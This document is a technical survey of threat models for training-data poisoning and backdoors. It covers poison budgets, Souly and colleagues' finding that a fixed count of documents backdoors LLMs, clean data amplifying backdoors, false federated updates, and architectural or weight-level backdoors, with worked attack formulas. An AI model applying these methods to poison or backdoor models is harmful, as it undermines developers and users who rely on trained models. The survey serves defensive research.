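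Coordination means how many participants the attacker controls and whether they share information or plan together. The number alone is not enough to describe the attacker, because the same number of participants can do more when they coordinate. Suppose a server takes the median of five updates, and the two honest ones are 1.0 and 1.1. If the three hostile clients all send 40, the median is 40. If they act separately and happen to send −50, 40 and 90, the median is 1.1, an honest value, even though they are still a majority and can send any value.

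Timing covers when the attacker can act, how often, and whether they can react between actions. According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, the effect of poisoning clients once at the start may fade quickly, while a repeated attack can last throughout training. Repetition can also help an attacker avoid notice. In the traffic study, Huang and colleagues retrained the detector every week on whatever traffic it had not rejected, so an attacker who began with a little junk traffic and added more each week could eventually get amounts past the detector that would have stood out at the beginning.

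## How much training data can the attacker change, and in what way?

An attacker's control over training data depends on what kind of change they can make and how many examples they can change. Few attackers can change the data however they like. The web-page attacker can publish new pages but can't delete anyone else's, and a contractor who labels photographs can mislabel them but can't alter them. Researchers usually report the number of examples an attacker can change as a percentage of the training set, but for backdoors in language models that percentage is often a poor guide.

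### Kinds of change

Adding examples is usually the easiest change for an attacker to make, because a developer who scrapes the web or trains on users' emails lets outsiders supply training data. The legitimate examples all stay in the training set, so the attacker has to outweigh them or teach the model something they don't cover.

Removing examples takes more access than adding them. A data provider, for example, could leave records out of a dataset before passing it on. Removal does the most damage when only a few examples cover something the model needs to learn. If 10 of 1,000 patient records show a rare disease and an attacker deletes those ten, the model has no examples of the disease to learn from, whereas deleting ten ordinary records would hardly matter. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) found that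 almost all of the literature covers inserted or substituted content, and they recommend more work on deletion.

Replacing an example amounts to removing one and adding another. Some attackers can change only part of an example. A hostile labeller changes only the labels, while an attacker who buys lapsed web domains to poison an image dataset changes the images but not the captions.

"Clean label" can mean that the attacker can't set the labels or, as Fendley and colleagues use it, that every poisoned example has a label a human would judge correct. An attack can fit either meaning without fitting the other. An attacker who can change labels may leave them correct so that a reviewer notices nothing, while an attacker who buys lapsed domains can't change the captions but can make them wrong by replacing the pictures. Only the first meaning describes what an attacker can do, since the second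 is about how easily a reviewer could spot the poison.

Correct labels make a backdoor harder to plant. If an attacker puts a small patch on photographs of dogs that are already labelled "dog", the model can learn to recognise the dogs themselves and ignore the patch, as *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) explains. The paper cites earlier work that got round this problem by making the natural features less useful, so that the model had to rely on the patch.

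### A price for every change

Statisticians have studied corrupted samples since the 1960s, and they and learning theorists now have separate models for most of these kinds of access. Blanc and Valiant (2026), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, write the models in a single form. A cost function $\rho(x, x')$ gives the price of turning an example $x$ into $x'$. Leaving an example alone is free, and an infinite price rules a change out. The attacker may turn a sample $x_1, \dots, x_n$ into $x_1', \dots, x_n'$ if the average price is at most 1:

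$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho(x_i, x_i') \le 1$$

If a sample has 1,000 examples and the attacker's budget is $\eta = 1\%$, each change to an example has a weight, and the weights can average at most 1 per example, or 1,000 in total. In the strong contamination model, which learning theorists call "nasty noise", changing any example into any other has a weight of $1/\eta = 100$, so the attacker can make ten changes. The other models differ in which changes have a finite weight and are therefore allowed.

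| Model | Permitted change | Price of one change | Result for 1,000 examples at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong contamination ("nasty noise") | Any example into any other | 100 | The attacker replaces up to 10 examples |
| Agnostic noise | A label into another label | 100 | The attacker relabels up to 10 examples, with inputs unchanged |
| Subtractive contamination | An example into a blank | 100 | The attacker deletes up to 10 examples, and at least 990 remain |
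| Additive contamination (Huber's model) | A blank into any example | 0 | The attacker fills about 10 blanks, and the honest examples stay as they are |

Blanc and Valiant represent the additive model by putting blank slots into the sample. The attacker can fill these with any examples it likes but cannot change the honest ones, so its only limit is the number of blanks. With a 1% chance that each slot is blank, a sample of 1,000 has ten blanks on average and usually between seven and thirteen. Blanc and Valiant prove that this variation makes no important difference, and that the model is equivalent to one in which the attacker adds exactly ten examples.

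Huber's original version has no slots. The learner draws every example from a mixture of the honest distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and a distribution $\mathcal{E}$ that the attacker chooses:

$$\mathcal{D}' = (1-\eta)\,\mathcal{D} + \eta\,\mathcal{E}$$

Huber's attacker chooses the corruption before the sample is drawn, as does the attacker in most work on agnostic noise, while the strong contamination attacker sees the sample before choosing. These attackers differ in what they know, and every model in the table has a version for each kind.

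The same form covers attackers outside the table. For a clean-label attacker, changing an input costs 100 and changing a label costs infinity. Prices can also differ within one attack. If relabelling costs 50 and replacing costs 100, the attacker can relabel 20 examples, replace 10, or relabel 10 and replace 5. The junk-traffic attacker from Huang and colleagues' study, who can increase traffic but not reduce it, fits too. If $\bar{x}$ is the average traffic, let an increase from $x$ to $x'$ cost

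$$\rho(x, x') = \frac{x' - x}{0.1\,\bar{x}}$$

and let any decrease cost infinity. The budget then allows the attacker to raise average traffic by at most 10%.

Describing two attackers in the same form doesn't make their budgets comparable, because someone still has to decide how much each change counts against the budget. The form also assumes that this amount doesn't depend on the other changes, but in practice it often does. For example, someone who buys a lapsed domain pays once and can then replace every image the dataset lists there.

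What a defender can guarantee can depend on whether the attacker only adds examples or also removes them. Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, cite earlier results that show this difference for algorithms that have to run in a reasonable time. They also note that removal helps the attacker little if the attacker has to pick positions in the sample before the data is drawn, because the examples removed are then a random selection.

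### A share or a count?

In all of these models, the attacker's budget is a share of the training data. An attacker with a 1% budget can change 10 examples in a dataset of 1,000 and 10,000 in a dataset of a million. This suits a contractor who labels 1% of the examples however large the dataset gets, but not someone who has written ten web pages, because the number of pages stays at ten when a developer crawls more of the web.

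The share of training data an attacker can realistically poison also depends on their access. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that backdoor research has mostly assumed an outsider who controls at most 5% of the data, whereas a hostile model builder could poison all of it. A defence that works at 5% may therefore fail against the builder.

Earlier work on pretraining also measured poisoned data as a share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one), 0.1% is 260 million tokens. Souly and colleagues used poisoned documents that averaged 1,680 tokens, so an attacker would need about 155,000 of them to reach that share. If attacks required a constant share, they would get harder as models and their training sets grew.

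Souly and colleagues tested this by keeping the number of poisoned documents constant while the training set grew. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model for a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice as much data. For each of these eight combinations of model size and data, they inserted 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents at random positions in separate runs. They ran each setup three times, training 72 models in all.

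They measured success by comparing the perplexity of text a model wrote after ordinary prompts with that of text it wrote when the same prompts ended in the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and is far higher for gibberish than for prose. They considered a rise of 50 a noticeable effect. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training.

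At 1,680 tokens each, 250 documents come to about 420,000 tokens, which made up a very different share of each training set:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share from 250 documents | One poisoned token in every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million, half data | 6 billion | 0.007% | 14,000 |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 29,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 95,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 333,000 |
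| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 619,000 |

The runs with half and double the data matter because larger models tend to learn from fewer examples. If researchers only compared small models trained on little data with large models trained on a lot, the larger models' faster learning could hide the effect of dilution. Souly and colleagues got similar results when they changed the amount of data but kept model size fixed.

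They then varied the poisoned share of the data more widely, from 0.1% to 5%, in a set-up that needed less compute. They resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from the halfway point and planted a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. The backdoor had similar success rates in runs that had seen the same number of poisoned examples, whatever the share.

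The one exception was that the attack needed more poisoned examples when they were packed densely into a few batches. The model's weights change once per batch, so 100 poisoned examples in two batches affect only two updates, while the same examples spread over 100 batches affect 100. Souly and colleagues suggest that the attack needs a certain number of updates containing poison to work, but they didn't test this directly. An attacker whose documents are scattered at random through a huge crawl would rarely have this problem.

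The pattern also held in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them, and increased the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The curve they fitted to the results gives the attack's success rate for $\beta$ poisoned examples in a set of $n$:

$$\text{success rate} = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

According to this curve, the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80% success rate rises only slightly with dataset size, from about 30 in a set of 1,000 to about 34 in a set of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit about as well, so the curve is more reliable for summarising results within the range they tested than for predicting results beyond it.

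In the attack that made GPT-3.5-turbo switch to German, success passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. The number required changed much more with the learning rate. In sets of 1,000, cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number from 20 to 90. The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs therefore depends on the training recipe, which the developer chooses.

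### How far the number 250 goes

Souly and colleagues tested whether backdoors could make a model write gibberish, switch to German or comply with harmful requests. The 250-document figure comes only from the gibberish experiments. Gibberish is about the simplest thing a backdoor could produce, since the model needn't do anything well. The experiments don't show that 250 documents could teach a model something more useful to an attacker, or that the number would hold for models much larger than 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues ask whether more complex behaviours need more data.

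Later fine-tuning studies also support counting poisoned examples rather than measuring their share of the training set, but they find different thresholds. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a threshold of around 50 poisoned examples in training sets of 1,000 to 10,000, for models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in an agent, a model that can run commands and use other software. They varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 training runs. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up almost half of the training set, and became common from about 1,000. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so this is a weaker test of dilution than Souly and colleagues' hundredfold range.

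The clearest limit so far comes from pretraining. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make models run an attacker's command after they had become working agents. 250 poisoned documents had no effect on the models they trained, which had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. This is consistent with the gibberish result, because the behaviour was harder and the researchers measured it after several further stages of training on clean data, whereas Souly and colleagues measured theirs directly after pretraining.

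Larger counts did not give a clear threshold either. Hu and colleagues put 50,000 documents containing a rare-string trigger into the training data of each of three models and checked whether the model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts. The success rate was 0.6% of test prompts for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. The poisoned shares were 0.07%, 0.025% and 0.01%, so neither the count nor the share explains the order of the success rates. Each rate comes from a single training run, and chance may account for much of the difference. When they trained the largest model three times with more poisoned data, the success rate ranged from 3.8% to 20%.

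Their main experiments are more reliable, and they show that the same poisoning budget can be far more effective against one model than another. All three models trained on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, so the number and share of poisoned tokens were the same for each. With an ordinary file path as the trigger, average success was 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7%, in order of model size.

Some researchers still set the attacker's budget as a share of the training data, which can complicate comparisons between models. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) uses budgets of 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001% of tokens for models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and gives larger models proportionally more training data. At each share, the largest model is trained on 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest. If the largest model proved easier to poison,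 either its size or the extra poisoned tokens could explain the result.

For untargeted attacks, there is a better case for using the share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of language models, one on clean data and one with a share $\varepsilon$ of corrupted tokens, and compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase was roughly a power of the share:

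$$\Delta(\varepsilon) \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

A simple argument gives $a = 2$. Training on the mixture minimises $(1-\varepsilon)L_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon L_{\text{poison}}$, which moves the best weights by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$. Near its minimum, the clean loss rises roughly with the square of that distance, so halving the poisoned share would cut the damage to a quarter. Halder and colleagues measured powers that weren't whole numbers and that changed with model size and training time, and much of their paper is about why the simple argument fails.

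They didn't hold the count constant while adding clean data, so their results don't test one measure against the other. But the difference between goals has a plausible explanation. When poison is meant to make a model worse in general, clean examples of the same sort of text counteract it. Clean data normally contain no examples of a backdoor's trigger, so they don't counteract what the model learns about the trigger from the poison.

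### When clean data helps the attacker

Clean data can even help someone planting a backdoor, by teaching the model when not to misbehave. In Pallakonda and colleagues' experiments, the number of poisoned examples determined whether the backdoor took hold, but their share of the training data affected how well it stayed hidden. Among models in which it took hold, 31 of the 36 trained on no more poisoned than clean examples misbehaved on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger, compared with only 7 of the 27 trained on mostly poisoned examples.

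Clarke and colleagues found a stronger effect, in which the backdoor barely existed until they added clean data. They told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 5,000 of these lists, none of which contained German. Earlier research had shown that a model can acquire another model's behaviour by training on its seemingly unrelated output, but this copy never answered in German.

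The researchers then mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. This cut the poisoned share from 100% to under 5%. The new model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never answered users with other names in German. Training longer on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect, and using twenty times as many poisoned lists produced German answers at most 4% of the time.

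With the training set fixed at 30,000 examples, the rate was zero when none of the data was poisoned, 58.7% when 30% was, and zero when all of it was. Testing only the two extremes would therefore make the poison look harmless.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a small regression model. In the poisoned data, the number task and the name Michael always appear together, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German. It mostly credits the task, which is the more prominent feature, and later conversations don't involve number lists. Clean lists show that the task occurs without German, which leaves the name. If $n_p$ is the number of poisoned examples and $n_c$ the number of clean ones, the model passes on a fraction

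$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

of the habit when the trigger appears. The number $q$ runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data of exactly the same kind, and $a$ and $c$ describe how strongly training resists crediting the task and the name. Clarke and colleagues use $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$ as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, $L$ is about 0.03. Adding 5,000 clean examples with $q = 1$ raises it to 0.63, and 100,000 raise it to 0.76. Without clean data, even 100,000 poisoned examples leave it at 0.03.

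The formula also implies that clean data can't make up for too little poison. However many clean examples there are, $L$ stays below $1/(1 + c/n_p)$, which is 0.25 for 500 poisoned examples. In the experiments, too, the effect appeared only with about 500 or more poisoned lists, alongside 100,000 clean ones.

The attack worked only when the clean data resembled the poisoned data. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean lists with general instructions and answers, the German output disappeared. It also disappeared when they removed the names from all the examples, because nothing then distinguished the poisoned examples from the clean ones.

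Clean examples also strengthened backdoors in tasks other than number lists. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned models on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asked for the name of a bird and got an obsolete one. The models then talked like someone from the 19th century in at most 10% of answers to Michael. When the researchers added 20,000 examples in which other users got current names, the rate rose above 70% in both models tested. In a small classifier of handwritten digits, clean examples raised the backdoor's success rate from 9.8% to 60.5% on digit classes the attacker had never poisoned.

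The effect has exceptions, and the formula doesn't cover all of them. One of the two language models learned the German habit from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data. With a simpler training algorithm than usual, it didn't learn the habit even from the mixture. Clean data also weakened the backdoor when there was so much of it that the average batch held less than one poisoned example. Both language models are small, and nobody has shown the effect in pretraining.

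Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning runs on harmful requests probably couldn't have revealed it. For every harmful request with a trigger, they included one without a trigger that the model was supposed to refuse. Their data therefore already contained the contrast that Clarke and colleagues had to add, and the runs differed mostly in their unrelated data.

These results make a poison budget harder to state. If the developer already has 100,000 clean lists, an attacker needs to supply only the 5,000 poisoned ones. If not, the attacker may have to supply all 105,000, although 100,000 of them are harmless on their own. A useful budget therefore includes the number of examples the attacker contributes, the number that are poisoned, and the size and type of the data around them. The surrounding data also matters to defenders, because a developer who checked the 5,000 lists by training a model on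 them alone would have seen no German.

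## What more can an attacker do by altering updates, code or weights?

Unlike a data poisoner, an attacker who can alter updates, code or weights doesn't have to rely on somebody else's training procedure to change the model. How much difference this makes depends on the kind of model, how the server combines updates and how long training lasts.

### Why false updates can do whatever false data can

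An attacker who controls the updates that a set of clients sends can achieve anything a data poisoner can achieve with the same clients. If false data on a phone would make its training software send the update $u$, the attacker can run the same software on the same data and send $u$ too. Computing $u$ requires the current weights, but the server sends those to every client it picks. This comparison assumes that both attackers have the same clients, but in practice a data poisoner can usually reach more of them.

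Direct control of updates matters most when the server takes a plain average, which one hostile client can set to any value, as in the earlier example with five clients. The general formula is short. Take ten clients with equal weights, where the tenth is hostile and knows the other nine updates, $u_1$ to $u_9$. To make the average equal some chosen $a$, it solves for its own update:

$$\frac{1}{10}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{9}u_i + u_{10}\Big)=a \quad\Longrightarrow\quad u_{10}=10a-\sum_{i=1}^{9}u_i$$

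Suppose the model has two weights and the honest updates add up to (9, −4.5). If the attacker wants an average of (−1, 0), all ten updates have to add up to (−10, 0), so the hostile client sends (−19, 4.5). The attacker can use the same calculation to replace the whole model in one round. To move the weights from $w_t$ to $w^*$, the average has to be $w^* - w_t$. The survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) lists this as "model replacement".

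To use the formula, a client needs only the total of the other updates, and *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) shows how to estimate it. A client that took part in the previous round has seen the weights before and after, so it can calculate the sum of all the updates and subtract its own to get the others' total, $S_{t-1}$. If the client uses this in place of the current total $S_t$, the average misses its target by $(S_t - S_{t-1})/10$, which is small when honest updates change slowly. The estimate is worse if the server picks different clients each round, as in Gboard, because the old total came from other phones.

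### Updates that no data can produce

A data poisoner can't choose an update freely, because the client's software computes it from the data. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this restriction with the function $\max(x, y)$, which returns the larger of two numbers. Raising the larger number a little raises the maximum by the same amount, and changing the smaller one a little has no effect. The gradient with respect to either number is therefore 0 or 1 whatever the data (leaving ties aside). An attacker who writes the update directly can send any value, such as 7.

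The restriction is looser in a real model, where training multiplies that 0 or 1 by the effect of the maximum on the loss. But suppose $x$ and $y$ are weights in the model, currently 3 and 2, that affect the output only through their maximum. The gradient with respect to $y$ is then zero for every possible training example, so poisoned data can't move $y$ in that step.

Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) point out in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* that an attacker who can only choose an image controls too few numbers to set every part of the update independently. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, while a neural network usually has far more weights.

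Tighter limits on the data shrink the set of possible updates further. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, describe a series of nested sets, in which $\mathbb{R}^d$ contains every possible update to a model with $d$ weights:

$$G_{\text{labels only}} \subseteq G_{\text{valid data}} \subseteq G_{\text{any input}} \subseteq \mathbb{R}^d$$

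In a simple spam filter, logistic regression turns an email's features $x$ into a probability $p$ that the email is spam. If $y$ is 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail, the gradient for one email is $(p - y)x$. When $p = 0.8$, an attacker who controls only the label can choose between gradients of $-0.2x$ and $0.8x$. An attacker who writes the email can also choose $x$, and with it the direction of the gradient.

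An attacker limited to a small set of possible updates can still do harm. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi studied an attacker who can only flip labels. In each round, the attacker ranks the examples under their control by how far relabelling each one would turn the average gradient away from its honest direction, then flips the highest-ranked ones until the budget runs out. For logistic regression with plain averaging, they proved that this choice of flips is optimal in each round. In their experiments, flipping 5% of the labels reduced accuracy or made training unstable.

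They also found that access to more examples can help an attacker more than permission to flip a larger share of them. In a batch of 1,000, an attacker who controls 50 examples and flips them all makes as many changes as one who controls 500 and flips a tenth, but the second attacker can choose the 50 most damaging flips. Both attackers see the current model and plan their flips again every round, which few real labellers could do.

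### When poisoned data can match false updates

Farhadkhani and colleagues' 2022 paper proves that in one kind of system these restrictions don't matter in the end. The system is personalised federated learning, in which each user $n$ has a local model $\theta_n$ and the server keeps a global model $\rho$ that all of them share. In its simplest version, training minimises

$$\sum_n \mathcal{L}_n(\theta_n, D_n) + \lambda\sum_n \lVert\rho-\theta_n\rVert^2$$

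The first sum fits each local model to its user's data $D_n$. The second is a penalty that keeps the local models close to the global one. In each round, user $n$ sends the gradient of their own penalty, $g_n = 2\lambda(\rho - \theta_n)$, and the server moves $\rho$ against the sum of these gradients. An honest user's data therefore affects the global model only through their local model.

The theorem makes four main assumptions:

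- Each user's loss is convex.
- A user who supplies enough data generated by some model will get a local model as close to it as they like, whatever data the other users supply. Farhadkhani and colleagues call this "local PAC* learning" and prove it for linear and logistic regression.
- The server's learning rate is constant, and the attacker's false updates settle down to a fixed value.
- The attacker can supply as much data as the attack needs.

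Under these assumptions, an attacker can move the global model to a chosen target with false updates if and only if they can move it arbitrarily close to that target with poisoned data.

The construction works backwards from the false update to the data. In an example with ten users and a single-weight model, setting $\lambda = 1/2$ means that each user sends $\rho - \theta_n$. The nine honest users have so much data that their local models stay at 1. The attacker wants the global model at −3.

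The attacker starts by finding the false update that would hold the global model at −3. There, each honest user sends −3 − 1 = −4, which makes −36 in total, so the attacker would have to keep sending 36. An honest client would send 36 if its local model satisfied $-3 - \theta = 36$, which gives $\theta = -39$. For any target $\rho^*$ and final false update $g$, the formula is

$$\theta = \rho^* - \frac{g}{2\lambda}$$

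The attacker now only has to make unmodified software learn a local model of −39. To do this, the attacker takes random inputs and labels them with that model, so an input of 2 gets the label −78. With enough of these examples, the local model approaches −39 and the global model approaches −3, the average of nine 1s and one −39. The attacker has therefore carried out the averaging attack by changing only the training data.

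The attack can require very little data. In linear regression, one example is enough, but its input has to grow in proportion to the number of users and its answer with the square of that number, so a basic check for outliers could catch it. Farhadkhani and colleagues also attacked a classifier of handwritten digits, aiming to make it read every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2 and so on. They needed 2,000 poisoned images against 60,000 honest ones. The poisoned images had pixel values outside the valid range, and an attack limited to valid images needed significantly more.

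A cap on each user's data breaks the last step of the construction. The learning guarantee requires enough data, and how much is enough depends on what the other users supply, so under a cap the attacker's local model may stop well short of −39. Shejwalkar and colleagues recommend such a cap as a low-overhead defence against data poisoning, but it does nothing against an attacker who writes updates directly. The guarantee also depends on summing the loss over each user's examples, as Farhadkhani and colleagues do. It fails if the loss is averaged, because extra examples then add no weight against the penalty.

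The theorem also fails when the number of rounds is limited, because it compares where training eventually settles. Suppose the global model in the example starts at 1 and the learning rate is 0.01. The poisoned data closes a tenth of the remaining gap each round, so after ten rounds the model is only at about −1.6. An attacker who writes updates can move the model to −3 immediately by sending 400 in the first round, then send 36 in every later round. A poisoner who knew that training would stop after ten rounds could aim past −3 here by using data from a model at about −60, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that this always works. It also doesn't cover false updates that keep changing to stop the model from settling.

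Neural networks generally don't satisfy the learning guarantee. Swapping two neurons changes the weights without changing what the network computes, so data can't determine a single set of weights. Farhadkhani and colleagues extend the result only to the last layer of a network, with the other layers fixed.

Where the theorem does apply, limits that researchers had proved for false updates also hold when hostile users only supply data. For example, if $F$ of $N$ users are hostile, no algorithm can guarantee that the global model's error stays below $F/(N-F)$ times the largest disagreement between honest users. With one hostile user in ten, this factor is one ninth.

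### Neural networks and robust servers

Researchers usually let an attacker who writes updates act in every round, but let a data poisoner act only once, before training, so comparisons between the two also reflect a difference in timing. Bouaziz and colleagues removed this difference by letting both attackers recalculate their attack at every step. Both attackers also knew the current weights and had some data like the victim's.

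Their data poisoner first computes the harmful gradient it would send if it could. It then searches for images whose gradient is as close as possible to that one, adjusting the pixels step by step within their valid range. The method comes from privacy research, where attackers use it to reconstruct someone's training images from the gradients that person sent. Those gradients came from real images, but there may be no images that produce the gradient the poisoner wants.

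With plain averaging and ordinary gradient descent, false gradients reduced an image classifier to random guessing when they made up 1% of each batch. Poisoned images at the same proportion made training collapse in three runs out of four. Against Adam, a popular training algorithm that rescales gradients, false gradients still succeeded, but poisoned images only slowed training. So poisoned data can sometimes do as much damage as false gradients, even in a neural network, but less reliably. The poisoned images also did less damage when they had to look more like real ones.

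Other researchers have compared what a server can guarantee against each attacker. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, asked whether defending against arbitrary updates is excessive if the real threat is poisoned data. They considered $n$ workers (machines that play the part of clients), of which $f$ are corrupt. They proved that when the corrupt workers can only poison their own data, no algorithm of the usual gradient-based kind can guarantee an error below the order of

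$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{\zeta^2}{\mu}$$

Here $\zeta^2$ measures how much the honest workers' gradients differ from one another, and $\mu$ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. They then showed that a server using a trimmed mean can reach an error of the same order even when the corrupt workers can send anything. Using a defence built for the stronger attacker against the weaker one therefore does not increase the order of the error.

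The proof shows why poisoned data is enough to cause this error. Suppose most workers hold one kind of data and a few hold another. The server can't tell whether those few are corrupt or honest with unusual data, so it has to risk a mistake in one case or the other. The corrupt workers can therefore cause the error by sending only what an honest worker could send.

The same paper compares two ways to distribute poisoned data across workers. If the attacker corrupts $b$ of the $m$ examples on every worker, the error is on the order of $(b/m)(\sigma^2/\mu)$, where $\sigma^2$ measures variation within each worker's data. So when data differ a lot between workers, corrupting all the examples on 10% of workers causes more error than corrupting 10% of the examples on every worker.

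These guarantees concern how well a model fits the honest workers' data. In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025) found that false updates can do more damage to accuracy on new data. They measured stability, which is how much swapping a single honest training example can change the trained model. A model that depends heavily on individual examples may do much worse on new data than on its training data.

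Nine workers are enough to show the attack in their proof. Each sends one number. Three honest workers send 1, three other honest workers send −1, and the remaining three are hostile. The server uses a robust rule called SMEA, which in this case averages the six numbers with the smallest spread. If the hostile workers send 2, the server averages the 1s and the 2s and gets 1.5. Suppose one training example changes, so that an honest worker sends 0.99 instead of 1. The hostile workers are watching for this and send a million instead of 2. The server discards their numbers, averages the six honest ones and gets almost exactly 0. Changing a single example causes this same shift in every round.

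Data poisoners can't copy this attack, because no gradient in the example can exceed 1 and so poisoned data can't make a worker send 2. They also have to choose their data before training starts and can't react to what honest workers send. Part of the gap therefore comes from timing, the difference that Bouaziz and colleagues removed from their comparison.

Leaving out constant factors, Boudou and colleagues proved that poisoned data makes the model less stable by $f/(n-f)$, while false updates can do so by $\sqrt{f/(n-2f)}$. For 15 workers, this gives:

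| Corrupt workers out of 15 | Poisoned data | False updates |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 1.41 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 2.65 |

The proof covers convex losses, the SMEA rule and cases where at least a third of the workers are corrupt. In simulations with 15 workers, false updates also did more damage when fewer than a third were corrupt, but nobody has proved whether the gap in that case is more than a constant factor. The result doesn't contradict Farhadkhani and colleagues' 2022 theorem, because that theorem assumes the server simply adds up the gradients it receives.

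Boudou and colleagues suggest using zero-knowledge proofs to limit an attacker who writes updates. With this cryptographic technique, a client could prove that its update came from a dataset it committed to at the start, without revealing the data. A hostile client could then do no more than a data poisoner. The server would still need a robust rule, because the proof doesn't rule out poisoned data.

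### Control of the training process

An attacker who can change the training code can do everything they could do with false data or false updates. A few extra lines can insert examples while training runs, alter the loss or overwrite the weights. Access to the code can also make up for not knowing the developer's data or model. Someone who tampers with a library may never see either, but the library runs where both are available, so the hidden code can use them to calculate an attack during training. The main obstacle is that other people can read the code and may notice the change.

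Control over the order of the data is a much narrower kind of access, but it can change a model without any false examples. Suppose a model has one weight $w$, which starts at 0, and each step moves it halfway towards the next example. The data consists of two 0s and two 10s. If the 0s come first, $w$ goes 0, 0, 5, 7.5. If the 10s come first, it goes 5, 7.5, 3.75, 1.875. Smaller steps and repeated passes in fresh random orders reduce the effect. This kind of attacker has a poison budget of zero, so anyone who inspects the dataset will find nothing wrong with it.

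Training software normally shuffles the data with random numbers, so an attacker who controls the random number generator also controls the order of the data. Random numbers usually set the model's starting weights too, and they determine which parts of the network dropout switches off, which the Dropout Attack manipulates. In federated learning, they determine which clients the server picks, so an attacker with very few clients could gain a great deal by having the server pick them in every round.

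A network's architecture is its layout, which the designer chooses before training sets the weights. A hostile designer can build in a backdoor by adding a component that detects a trigger, such as a small checkerboard in the corner of an image, and passes a strong signal straight to the output. If the component doesn't depend on trained weights, the backdoor remains even when the developer trains the model from scratch on clean data. Duddu and colleagues note that the designer would have to keep the model's overall capacity normal to avoid detection.

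Someone who supplies pretrained weights can choose every number in the model. They can do at least as much as someone who poisons the pretraining data, because they could train their own copy on poisoned data and supply the result. Their control ends at delivery, after which the developer's fine-tuning changes the weights. The supplier may not know what data the developer will use, but a planted backdoor can survive fine-tuning.

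The roles in Duddu and colleagues' scheme help to show who holds each kind of access:

| What the attacker alters | Who normally controls it | What limits the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Data owners and data providers | The training procedure decides what effect the data has |
| Updates | Federated clients, or whoever has broken into them | The aggregation rule, and how often the server picks the client |
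| Training code | Code providers and the model trainer | Other people can review the code |
| Data order and random numbers | The model trainer, or the code provider through a library | Only genuine examples are available, unless the attacker has other access |
| Architecture | The model provider, or a trainer who designs the model | The design has to look normal and perform well |
| Pretrained weights | The model provider | Later training changes them, and the developer can test them |

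The model trainer, who appears most often in the table, also chooses settings such as the learning rate, which data owners and data providers can't change. Souly and colleagues' backdoor needed far fewer poisoned examples at a higher learning rate, so a hostile trainer who adds no poison could still make a supplier's poison more effective by raising the learning rate. That change might look like an ordinary choice.

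## What does the attacker need to know?

Unlike someone who tampers with training code, a data poisoner usually has to write the poison before training starts, without having seen the model or most of the data. Attackers can know more or less about five things:

- The model: its features, architecture, training algorithm and parameters.
- The training data: the actual examples, or only what such data generally look like.
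- Other participants' updates, in federated learning.
- The defence: which method the developer uses, and with what settings.
- The system's responses: its answers to queries, or whether a filter let a poisoned example through.

An attacker can know a lot about one part of a learning system and nothing about another. For example, an attacker who breaks into phones in a federated system can read the current model but not other users' data. *FRAME* (2025), a framework for assessing risks to machine-learning systems, lists the training data, "surrogate" data that resembles it, and feedback from the model as separate resources.

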